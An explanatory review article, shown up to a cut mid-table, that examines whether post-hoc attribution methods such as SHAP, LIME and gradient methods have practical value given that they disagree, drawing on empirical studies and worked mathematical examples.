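# Do post-hoc attribution methods have any practical benefit, given that they disagree?

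## What attribution methods do and why their value is doubted

Post-hoc attribution methods are used to explain single predictions of a trained machine-learning model without changing the model. They give each input feature a score, called an attribution, that is meant to show how much the feature contributed to the output. A feature can be an entry on a form, a word in a text or a pixel in an image. The best-known methods are SHAP, LIME and a family of gradient-based methods. Two methods applied to the same prediction of the same model often rank the features differently, and sometimes differ on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. These disagreements raise the question of whether the scores have any practical use.

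A refused loan application shows what the output of an attribution method looks like. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a model on loan applications from 1970s Germany and computed SHAP scores for applicants it refused. The model gave one of them a 70% probability of being a bad credit risk, above the 25% threshold for refusal. On a bar chart of this applicant's three largest scores, the longest bar is for the length of the loan (48 months, against an average of around 18 among approved applicants). The next is for the checking account, which held between 0 and 200 marks. Both bars point towards refusal, while the third, for credit history, points towards approval.

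The length of a bar shows the size of a feature's contribution, and its direction shows the sign. People who use these charts pay attention to both. In interviews for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), 21 of 26 practitioners from health care and policy mentioned checking the sign of particular features, such as whether salary counted towards approving a loan.

### Who reads the scores

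Attribution methods are used mostly by developers, according to *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), which draws on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Engineers there used attributions to check before release whether a model's most important features made sense. They hope to catch spurious features, which predict the label in the data for an accidental reason. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of X-ray images from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time in a corner of its images and has far more cancer cases, so a model may learn to rely on the stamp instead of the tissue. A developer who already suspects the stamp can run the model on images with and without it. But nobody can list every spurious feature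 in advance, and attributions are supposed to show developers where to look.

Other readers consult a model's advice when making decisions. Bhatt and colleagues found that loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators do this. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, uses a doctor as its example. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor then uses medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction.

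The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied rarely showed explanations to the people affected by a decision, although the law increasingly entitles those people to some explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of decisions based on high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. In the United States, a creditor who refuses an application must state the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks those reasons with Shapley values, which SHAP also uses. Van den Bulck and colleagues, however, think a lay reader cannot be expected to know what a raw score of +0.135 means, and they study language models that turn such scores into a letter.

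Scientists are a smaller audience for attribution methods. They hope that a model that predicts well could help people discover important features nobody had noticed, a possibility Zhou and colleagues also mention. This use is more demanding than debugging because scientists want to learn about the world, and an attribution score describes only the model.

### How the methods get their numbers

**Gradient methods** measure how the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. If S is the score that the network computes for a class and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, then

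attribution of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

The method relies on the fact that even a very complicated function is nearly straight over a small enough range. Near the given image, S is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, and the derivatives are the weights. A pixel with a large derivative needs to change very little to move the score a lot. Calculating the derivatives takes a single backward pass through the network, so it needs very little compute. However, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can matter greatly and still have a gradient near zero, because the output has levelled off. For example, once a stamp on an X-ray is clearly legible, slightly more ink may not change the score.

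Several refinements exist:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients, which gives a less speckled picture.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the real one, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in each feature. The resulting scores add up to the difference in output between the two ends.
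- Grad-CAM works on a late layer inside the network, where each "feature map" is a coarse grid of responses to some pattern. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the steps: average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map, add up the maps with those weights, and keep only the positive part. The result is a blurry heat map that one can stretch to the size of the image.

All of these methods need a model whose output varies smoothly with its input. The German loan model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Its output changes in steps, so gradients don't help explain it.

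**LIME** needs no access to the inside of the model at all. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the coefficients as attributions. With f for the complex model and g for the simple one, LIME looks for the g that minimises

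Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight for closeness to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, in practice a cap on the number of features. Someone has to choose how to alter the input, what counts as close and how many features to keep. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the complex model curves sharply even very close to the original input. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, adds that LIME's results can vary with how the copies are generated.

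**SHAP** comes from game theory. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, divides the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members and the prediction as the proceeds:

φᵢ = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

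S is the set of features that come before feature i in an ordering, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

In an invented example with two features, the average risk over all applicants is 0.30. Knowing only the length of the loan raises the predicted risk to 0.50, knowing only the account balance raises it to 0.40, and knowing both raises it to 0.70. If length comes first, it adds 0.20 and the balance adds the remaining 0.20. If the balance comes first, it adds 0.10 and length adds 0.30. On average, length gets 0.25 and the balance gets 0.15, which sum to the difference between 0.30 and 0.70. The two features add 0.10 more together than they do separately, and the averaging splits this surplus evenly.

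SHAP scores always sum to the difference between the model's score for a case and its average score. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) shows a real chart for a declined applicant whose score for "good credit" was 0.32, against an average of 0.7, so the attributions sum to −0.38. LIME's scores have no such total to check against. Exact SHAP scores take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty features. Beyond that, software uses sampling, or shortcuts for particular kinds of model such as tree ensembles.

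LIME and SHAP are more closely related than they appear. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields exactly the Shapley values if its closeness weights are replaced with a particular formula and its complexity penalty is dropped. LIME's original weights were chosen by judgement, so the two methods ordinarily give different numbers.

Integrated Gradients, SHAP and, in its own way, LIME also need a *baseline*, the value or distribution that stands in for a feature the method treats as absent, because most models cannot run with a field left blank. The baseline might be zero, the training-data average, or a random draw from the training data. For a refused loan it might be an approved applicant, and Shanklin and colleagues favour one close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused this application rather than approving it. The same method can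 produce different scores if the baseline changes.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *faithfulness*, how accurately an attribution reflects what the model used, from *plausibility*, how convincing it looks to a person. If a chart ranks a tumour as the most important feature when the model actually used the time stamp, the chart is plausible to a radiologist but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination potentially the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's real reasoning.

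The *practical benefit* of an attribution is a measurable gain in a person's understanding, decisions or results over what the person achieves without it. An attribution can have this benefit without being faithful, as an example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answer, but they would still do better with them, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others. The example is artificial, and nobody would want to rely on such a system to find a fault in a model, but it shows that faithfulness and benefit have to be measured separately.

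### The sceptical argument

The case against attribution methods can be put in four steps:

1. The methods disagree: for the same prediction of the same model, they differ in the top features, their order or their sign.
2. So at most one of them is right.
3. A user cannot tell which one.
4. So none of them is of practical use.

Step 1 is a question of measurement. One runs several methods on the same predictions and counts how often they differ.

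Step 2 is mostly a mathematical question, because it holds only if the methods estimate the same quantity, which is far from obvious from the descriptions above. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in the input, while Shapley values divide the whole change in output from a baseline among the features. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two differing explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, since each follows from its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs.

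For step 3, the natural evidence is a test with a known answer. Looking at the chart is not enough because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge its faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the chart. But experimenters can build a model that must rely on a feature they planted, then see which methods find it. If one method reliably found it, users would have a reason to choose that method.

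Step 4 is about people, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments with people and records of use in the field.

Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from two studies. Zhou and colleagues ran a planted-feature test and concluded that none of the methods was fully satisfactory, which they think casts doubt on using attributions to find spurious features. In *Attribution Methods Assessment for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2023), Cuzzocrea, Ratul and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on models that detect attacks on computer networks and power systems. They concluded that both methods lack precision, generality and consistency, and that neither is better.

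Zhou and colleagues tested whether attributions were correct, and Cuzzocrea and colleagues tested whether they were consistent, both between the two methods and across similar cases. Neither study measured benefit to users, because neither had people make decisions or repair models, with or without attributions. The findings bear on steps 1 and 3. Reaching step 4 also requires assuming that an attribution is useless unless the user knows it is correct.

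For some uses that assumption looks too strong. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A developer in this position does not have to trust LIME, because they can check the suspicion against the data. A method that is often wrong may still be useful in this way, provided that false alarms take little effort to rule out and that nobody treats an explanation showing no problem as proof that the model has none. The refused applicant, however, cannot check the stated reasons and depends entirely on their being the real ones.

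The popularity of attribution methods doesn't show that they are beneficial either. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts, all of whom had used SHAP, LIME or both. Only 4 said that their explanation methods met their goals, but these are opinions from a very small sample. Measuring the benefit properly would require giving two groups of people the same cases and the same model's predictions, showing the attributions to only one group, and comparing how well each group does.

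## How much the methods disagree

Two attribution methods almost never give a feature exactly the same score. Few users expect them to, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales. To count disagreements, one therefore has to decide which differences matter. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first asked 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods in their daily work.

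Of the 25 people, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often seen the methods disagree. The 84% doesn't measure how many predictions the methods disagree on. Krishna and colleagues recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, whose members probably compare methods more than most users do.

Almost all of the interviewees (24) thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. To judge whether two explanations disagreed, they looked instead at whether both had the same top features (21 people), the same signs (19) and the same order among the top features (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features they cared about, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another,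 and would trust the prediction only with the first explanation.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, each of which compares two explanations of the same prediction. An invented example shows how they work. Suppose that two methods explain a credit decision with these top-3 lists:

- Method A: income (+), debt (−), age (+)
- Method B: debt (−), income (+), tenure (+)

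Both lists contain income and debt, so *feature agreement* is 2/3. Each of these features has the same sign in both lists, so *sign agreement* is also 2/3. But no feature is in the same position in both lists, so *rank agreement* is 0. *Signed rank agreement*, which requires the same position and the same sign, is also 0.

The other two measures compare rankings over a set of features that the user chooses. Suppose A puts tenure fourth, B puts age fourth, and the user chooses all four features. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the fraction of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, which here is four of six, or 0.67. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Each feature's rank differs by one place between A and B, so the coefficient is 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 0.6.

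The same two explanations therefore score anywhere from 0 to 0.67, depending on the measure. The score expected by chance also differs between measures. The last column of this table shows the average score for two random rankings of seven features with random signs. The first four measures use the top five features, and the last two use all seven.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented lists | Random rankings |
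|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both lists contain | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | Shared top features in the same position | 0 | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and same sign | 0 | 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.60 | 0 |

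For their main example, Krishna and colleagues compare the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random choice gives 0.71 on average. A score of 0.75 would therefore be only slightly above chance. Rank agreement, by contrast, can be 0 even when two methods order most features the same way. This happens if one method puts an extra feature at the top and leaves the rest in order, because every other feature moves down a place. Krishna and colleagues also describe a milder version that gives credit for near misses.

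### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods: LIME, plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input (the gradient multiplied by the feature's value) and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by sampling sets of features. For methods that rely on sampling, they used either enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or many more than earlier work recommended, so random error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found.

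Two of the four datasets are tables. One has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, with a label for whether COMPAS, a commercial tool used by judges, rated the defendant a high or low risk of reoffending. The other has twenty features for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. On the COMPAS data, with a neural network as the model, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. We can conclude little from this, because random rankings also score highest on those two measures.

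Rank correlation is more informative because its chance value is zero. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, it was negative for some defendants, so one method's order was partly the reverse of the other's. Rank agreement fell as the lists grew longer. Its chance value doesn't depend on list length, so the methods must have agreed more about the first few positions than about the later ones.

Among the gradient methods, plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. The first pair report a slope, while the second multiply a slope by a feature's value or by its change from a baseline. The same split appeared with logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the features, so the model's complexity can't be the whole cause. Complexity may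 still add to the problem, as disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network. Disagreement was also generally stronger on the German data, perhaps because twenty features can be ordered in far more ways than seven.

For text, Krishna and colleagues used a neural network that sorts news items into four topics, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of the words in an average item. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning they put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. Krishna and colleagues call this disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but two methods can pick many of the same words in a different order. For instance, plain gradient and Gradient × Input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected by chance. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4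 and 0.6 and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4, so the rankings were related, though often loosely.

The image results include both the best and the worst agreement in the study. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each image, such as the outline of an object, and agreed closely, with rank correlation of 0.90, feature agreement of 0.95 and even signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so their orderings of the pixels were practically unrelated.

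Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units explains the difference. That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the methods and the units, so it can't show which one is responsible. People reading heat maps also look at regions of an image rather than single pixels, so a fairer test for them would add up the gradient scores within each segment before comparing them.

Many pairs of methods therefore do disagree, as the first step of the sceptical argument claims, but some don't. LIME and KernelSHAP usually give much the same explanation on image segments, while plain gradient and Integrated Gradients usually give noticeably different ones on tabular data.

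### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Thirteen were graduate students or researchers at universities, and 12 worked in industry. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, with each pair explaining one COMPAS prediction by two different methods. In 68% of the answers, participants said the two charts mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't show how often people encounter disagreement at work. It does suggest that the six measures capture differences people can see. Everyone who compared plain gradient with SmoothGrad found at least some agreement, and everyone who compared it with Integrated Gradients found at least some disagreement.

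Participants favoured KernelSHAP most, choosing it in 66.7% of the disagreements it was part of, compared with 7.0% for Gradient × Input. In 38% of all cases, they picked neither chart and answered "it depends".

Their reasons had little to do with the model they were examining. About a third of the explanations they gave cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP are the methods to use for tabular data. Another 32% preferred the chart that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky for a developer who is looking for spurious features. If a model relies on the time stamp on an X-ray, for instance, a developer who picks the chart that looks sensible will miss the fault.

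One participant who answered "it depends" gave a better reason, writing that the choice depended on whether one wanted to compare the case with some baseline individual or describe how the model behaves close to the case. On that view, the two charts show different things and need not conflict.

Krishna and colleagues also asked people about disagreements in their everyday work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 said they encountered them, and 3 of the other 5 said they hadn't really paid attention. Seven of the 14 resolved disagreements with personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, and five had no way of resolving them. These 12 of the 14 are the 86% that the paper reports as using arbitrary rules or not knowing what to do.

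The remaining two would measure which explanation is more faithful. That is sensible, but there are many such measures. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares them on tabular data and finds that they disagree too.

### LIME against SHAP in attack detection

Cuzzocrea and colleagues compared only LIME and SHAP, but on larger tabular datasets. UNSW-NB15 has about 2.5 million records of network traffic with 49 features, and the other dataset has 78,377 records of disturbances in a power system with 128 features. They trained a random forest on each dataset to tell attacks from normal activity, explained the attacks with both methods, and counted how many top features the methods shared. LIME and SHAP shared less than a third of their top features in both datasets, and disagreed especially strongly when only the top one, two or three features were compared.

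This is a poor result for users who read only the top of the list, but it isn't directly comparable with the COMPAS scores. An overlap of 0.3 is impossible for the top five of seven features, while for the top three of 49 it is about five times the value expected by chance.

Cuzzocrea and colleagues also scored each method on its own, with two measures adapted from research on rule-based explanations. The first concerns *precision*. Take an attack, note its values on the k features with the largest attributions, and count how many normal records have exactly the same values:

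reverse precision = matching normal records / all normal records

A low number is supposed to be good. Here are some of the results. (The captions on the original tables name a different measure, but the rows contain reverse precision.)

| Features compared (k) | Network, LIME | Network, SHAP | Power, LIME | Power, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 81% | 59% | 52% |
| 3 | 31.5% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
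| 6 | 27% | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cuzzocrea and colleagues conclude from such figures that neither method is precise, because the explanation of an attack also fits normal traffic. The measure makes sense for a rule such as "if the protocol is UDP, then it is an attack", which means that the condition is enough and is therefore refuted by normal UDP traffic. But an attribution doesn't imply that any one feature's value is enough. Suppose a model raises the alarm only when the protocol is UDP *and* the number of packets is enormous. A faithful attribution would give both features high scores, and if the protocol ranked first, its value would match a lot of normal traffic. A high figure at k = 1 may therefore show only that the model combines features, as a random forest is meant to do.

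A low figure isn't proof of quality either. Two records often have the same protocol but rarely have exactly the same duration, so a useless method that always ranked finely measured quantities, such as duration, at the top would get an almost perfect score.

Even taken at face value, the results do not fit the claim that neither method is better. On the network data, LIME's top six features still match 27% of normal records, while SHAP's match 0.5%. By the paper's own measure, SHAP is far ahead on this data from about the fourth feature on, although the two methods are close on the power data.

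The second measure, *generality*, counts how many top features an attack shares with the attacks most similar to it. Cuzzocrea and colleagues found that even very similar attacks received drastically different attributions. The methods could be at fault, or the attributions could accurately reflect a random forest, whose output changes in steps. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

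*Evaluating Attribution Methods in Machine Learning Interpretability* (Alahy Ratul, Serra and Cuzzocrea, 2021), an earlier paper by three of the same authors, proposed the same kinds of measures, tried them on LIME and SHAP in two attack-detection applications, and reached the same conclusion. The two papers are best counted as one piece of evidence. Their solid finding is that LIME and SHAP overlap little. The findings on precision and generality could reflect either bad explanations or complicated models.

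### Changes that have nothing to do with the choice of method

A user who sticks to one method avoids disagreement between methods, but the attributions can still change for other reasons.

**Running the method again.** LIME and KernelSHAP both use random samples, so a second run gives slightly different scores. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this effect with a random forest that predicts from American census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For 120 people, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features were typically the same. The sampling was fairly generous, with 5,000 altered copies per LIME explanation, and fewer samples would give noisier results. Still, this variation is small compared with the differences between methods, and more computing power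 reduces it.

**Recoding a feature.** Data engineers often replace exact ages with age bands. Patel did this to the census data without retraining the model. In the coarsest version, with three bands of equal width, the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41. Banding changed KernelSHAP's score for age 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning the method did, depending on the bands. It changed LIME's score more than rerunning did in only two of six versions. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

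The top three features again typically stayed the same, so someone who uses an attribution only as a shortlist would notice no difference. But the size of the bars depends on a choice in data preparation, which matters if someone uses them to tell a customer how much age mattered. This is not necessarily a flaw in KernelSHAP, because the explanation changed in response to a changed input. Patel proves that banding age in this way has exactly the same effect on KernelSHAP as giving the unchanged model a different age for both the person and the people in the comparison group.

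**Swapping the model.** Several models can make the same prediction for different reasons. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared the models' SHAP scores in pairs, using only the test cases on which all five predicted the same class (68.3% on average). In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features. In 8.0%, they had none in common.

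Two tree-based models usually resembled each other (average rank correlation 0.68) more than either resembled the logistic regression (0.42). In the COMPAS data, one tree-based model and the logistic regression rated some of the same defendants high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model is the cause. A logistic regression cannot represent an interaction, such as experience counting for more among the highly educated, whereas trees can, and their SHAP scores reflect it. The reasoning is sound, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks:

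- Retraining one tree-based model with a new random seed gave a perfect correlation of 1.000, which Thackshanaramana treats as proof that chance in training plays no part. But that model, XGBoost, does no random sampling under its default settings, so the second training run probably just produced the same model again.
- The tree-based models had exact SHAP scores, while those for the logistic regression were estimates from 1,000 samples. One dataset has 856 features, and with so many the estimates may be poor. Some of the gap between trees and logistic regression could be sampling error.
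- The models matched only in the predicted class. One may have been 55% sure and another 95%, and SHAP explains the score, not the class.

Even so, the central point stands. Disagreement between models is different in kind from disagreement between methods. If two models rely on different features, their attributions *should* differ, and both can be faithful. A bank owes a refused applicant an explanation based on the model it actually used, and that explanation isn't false just because another model relies on different features. The other model does raise the question of why the bank chose this one. The problem is worse for scientists, who can't learn which features matter in the world from a ranking that changes when they replace one accurate model with another.

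Thackshanaramana proposes checking for this by training several models and reporting an explanation with confidence only if their attributions correlate well. When four models had an average correlation above 0.7 on a case, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. The check shows whether an explanation would stay much the same with a different model, but because all the scores come from SHAP, it can't show whether SHAP describes any of the models correctly.

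### Language models

On text classifiers, attribution methods may also favour certain words or positions in a sentence regardless of the text's meaning. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this with two small language models, BERT and its more recent successor ModernBERT. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of commas and full stops, and gave each sequence a random label. As expected, the trained models did no better than chance. Because the tokens had no relation to the labels, the token with the largest attribution should appear equally often in each of the 20 positions.

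Kamp and colleagues measured how far attribution was from an even spread across positions, on a scale from 0 to 1, over ten training runs. For ModernBERT on the commas and full stops, LIME scored 0.07, while plain gradient scored 0.66 and gave much more weight to the start of the sequence. ModernBERT mostly had less position bias than BERT, but more bias toward particular words and punctuation marks.

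Such a bias might come from the model instead of the method. A network trained on noise may still react strongly to the first token, in which case the gradient correctly reflects the model's behavior. Kamp and colleagues reply that all the methods should then show the same bias on the same model, but the methods did not. This implies that some of the bias comes from the methods, though it doesn't show which methods are right, particularly if they measure different things.

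They also ran a realistic test in which the models had to detect statements about cause and effect, and the models got nearly all of them right. Each text had three sentences, shown in every possible order. A method without position bias should highlight the decisive sentence wherever it appears. The biases were much smaller in this test. BERT's attributions somewhat favoured the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal statement. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP. The extreme results therefore seem to occur only in models that have learned nothing. BERT and ModernBERT are also tiny compared with the language models behind current chatbots, and they assign labels rather than write text, so the numbers may not apply to those larger models.

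In both tests, the method that differed most from the others was usually also the most biased. In the artificial data, this held for position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and for word bias in four of the six. An explanation that no other method supports therefore deserves some suspicion. But agreement doesn't show that an explanation is unbiased, because methods close to the majority were not reliably the least biased. Methods can also agree because they work in similar ways. Four of the six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared use gradients, and a majority vote among plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME would go against LIME whether or not the two gradient methods were right.

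Software can also combine the methods' rankings by a vote. Xu, Anguita and colleagues tried this with ten methods on everyday and medical images in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026). They judged each explanation by covering the 20 patches it ranked highest and checking how badly the classifier then did. Merging all ten methods did not reliably beat the best single method. On ImageNet, a standard photo collection, the classifier scored 0.34 with patches covered using the best single method and 0.37 using a simple average of all ten, where lower is better.

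The merged ranking improved when Xu and colleagues first selected a subset of explanations whose scatter around their consensus matched what the voting rule assumes. One such rule then reached 0.31. On a related measure, the share of predictions that changed, the best single method still did better on the same images. All these scores depend on covering parts of the image, which is a contested way to judge an explanation. Voting may produce a somewhat better ranking, but checking whether it finds the features a model really uses requires tests in which the experimenters already know those features.

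## What mathematics says about the disagreement

Two attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction without either making a mistake. An invented loan model is enough to show this. It approves anyone who owns a home or has a guarantor, or both, and refuses everyone else. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ OR x₂

where x₁ stands for the home and x₂ for the guarantor. An applicant who has both is at (1, 1), and the model approves the loan, so f = 1.

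Occlusion scores features by removing them one at a time and measuring how much the output changes. Either the home or the guarantor is enough to secure the loan, so removing only one of them doesn't change the output, and each scores 0.

With the baseline (0, 0), Shapley values compare the applicant with somebody who has neither a home nor a guarantor. Whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so each scores 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the comparison is with a homeowner who has no guarantor. The model also approves that person, so there is no difference to divide and both features score 0.

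| Calculation | Home | Guarantor | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | Would the model refuse this applicant if only this feature were missing? |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | How should the features share the credit for the difference from an applicant with neither? |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | How should they share the credit for the difference from a homeowner without a guarantor? |

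Each score correctly answers the question beside it. The two rows of zeros mean different things: that the applicant could do without either feature (occlusion), and that there is nothing to explain (the baseline (1, 0)). The second step of the sceptical argument, that at most one of the disagreeing methods is right, therefore does not hold in general.

A correct score can still mislead someone who is asking a different question. Suppose the bank required both a home and a guarantor, so that f = x₁ AND x₂. Sarpong and Commey use the same function, written as x₁ · x₂, in their own example of disagreement without error. Shapley values with the baseline (0, 0) are again 1/2 each, so the applicant would see the same chart as before. But an applicant who lost the guarantor would lose the loan under this model and keep it under the OR model. Occlusion distinguishes these two models, because each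 feature scores 1 under AND and 0 under OR, but it cannot distinguish the OR model from one that approves everybody, where both scores are also 0.

### Why the numbers differ

The choice of baseline matters even in models much simpler than OR. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated an outcome equal to X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise and trained a neural network to predict it. The feature X₂ has an average of 2. For a case where X₂ is 2, Integrated Gradients gives it a score of about 2 if the baseline is zero, which can make it the top-ranked feature. If the baseline is the average case, the score is about 0.

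Koenen and Wright then ran larger simulations with twelve features and compared each method's attributions with the true effects. When they rescaled the features to have an average of zero, which makes the two baselines the same, most methods tracked the true effects closely and so agreed with one another. The main exceptions were plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines". But their simulated features did not interact and were not correlated, so the simulations could not test interactions and correlations as possible causes.

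In the same study, the gradient methods did much better at separating relevant features from irrelevant ones. When only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome and the effects were linear, they separated the two groups almost perfectly. A slope is good evidence that the model uses a feature, even though it is a poor measure of how much that feature contributed to one prediction.

Interactions between features also cause disagreement. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of dealing with them. A *pure* effect is what a feature adds when it is the only one known, a *full* effect is what the output loses when that feature alone is missing, and a *partial* effect is the Shapley value, a compromise between the two. In the OR model with the baseline (0, 0), the home has a pure effect of 1, a partial effect of 1/2 and a full effect of 0.

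Herbinger and colleagues give an example containing the term 3 · X₁ · X₂, where X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If only X₁ is known, the effect of X₁ averages to zero. If all features are known, its effect is 3 · X₁ · X₂, and the Shapley value is half of that. They prove that when two such methods treat missing features in the same way, the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interaction terms, so the scores are identical in a model without interactions.

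Correlated features cause disagreement because there are two common ways to fill in a missing value. Suppose a model uses only income, but postcode predicts income fairly well. The *marginal* approach draws the missing income from the whole population, so postcode scores zero. The *conditional* approach draws it from people with the same postcode. Knowing the postcode then changes the expected output, so postcode gets a nonzero score.

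The marginal score better shows what the model computes, while the conditional score better shows what postcode reveals about the result, which might interest someone investigating discrimination. However, marginal sampling can create combinations that never occur in reality, and conditional sampling gives credit to features that the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree ensembles, offers both a marginal calculation and an approximately conditional one, so two analysts can both report "SHAP values" for the same prediction and get different numbers.

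The last cause is the size and shape of the neighbourhood that a method examines. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight well-known methods, gradient methods included, all fit a linear model to altered copies of the input, as LIME does. The methods differ only in how they alter the input and in what the linear model has to match. (The eighth method, missing from this table, is a variant of LIME.)

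| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds larger noise | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Shrinks all features very slightly towards zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Shrinks all features by anything from nothing to 100% | Slopes |
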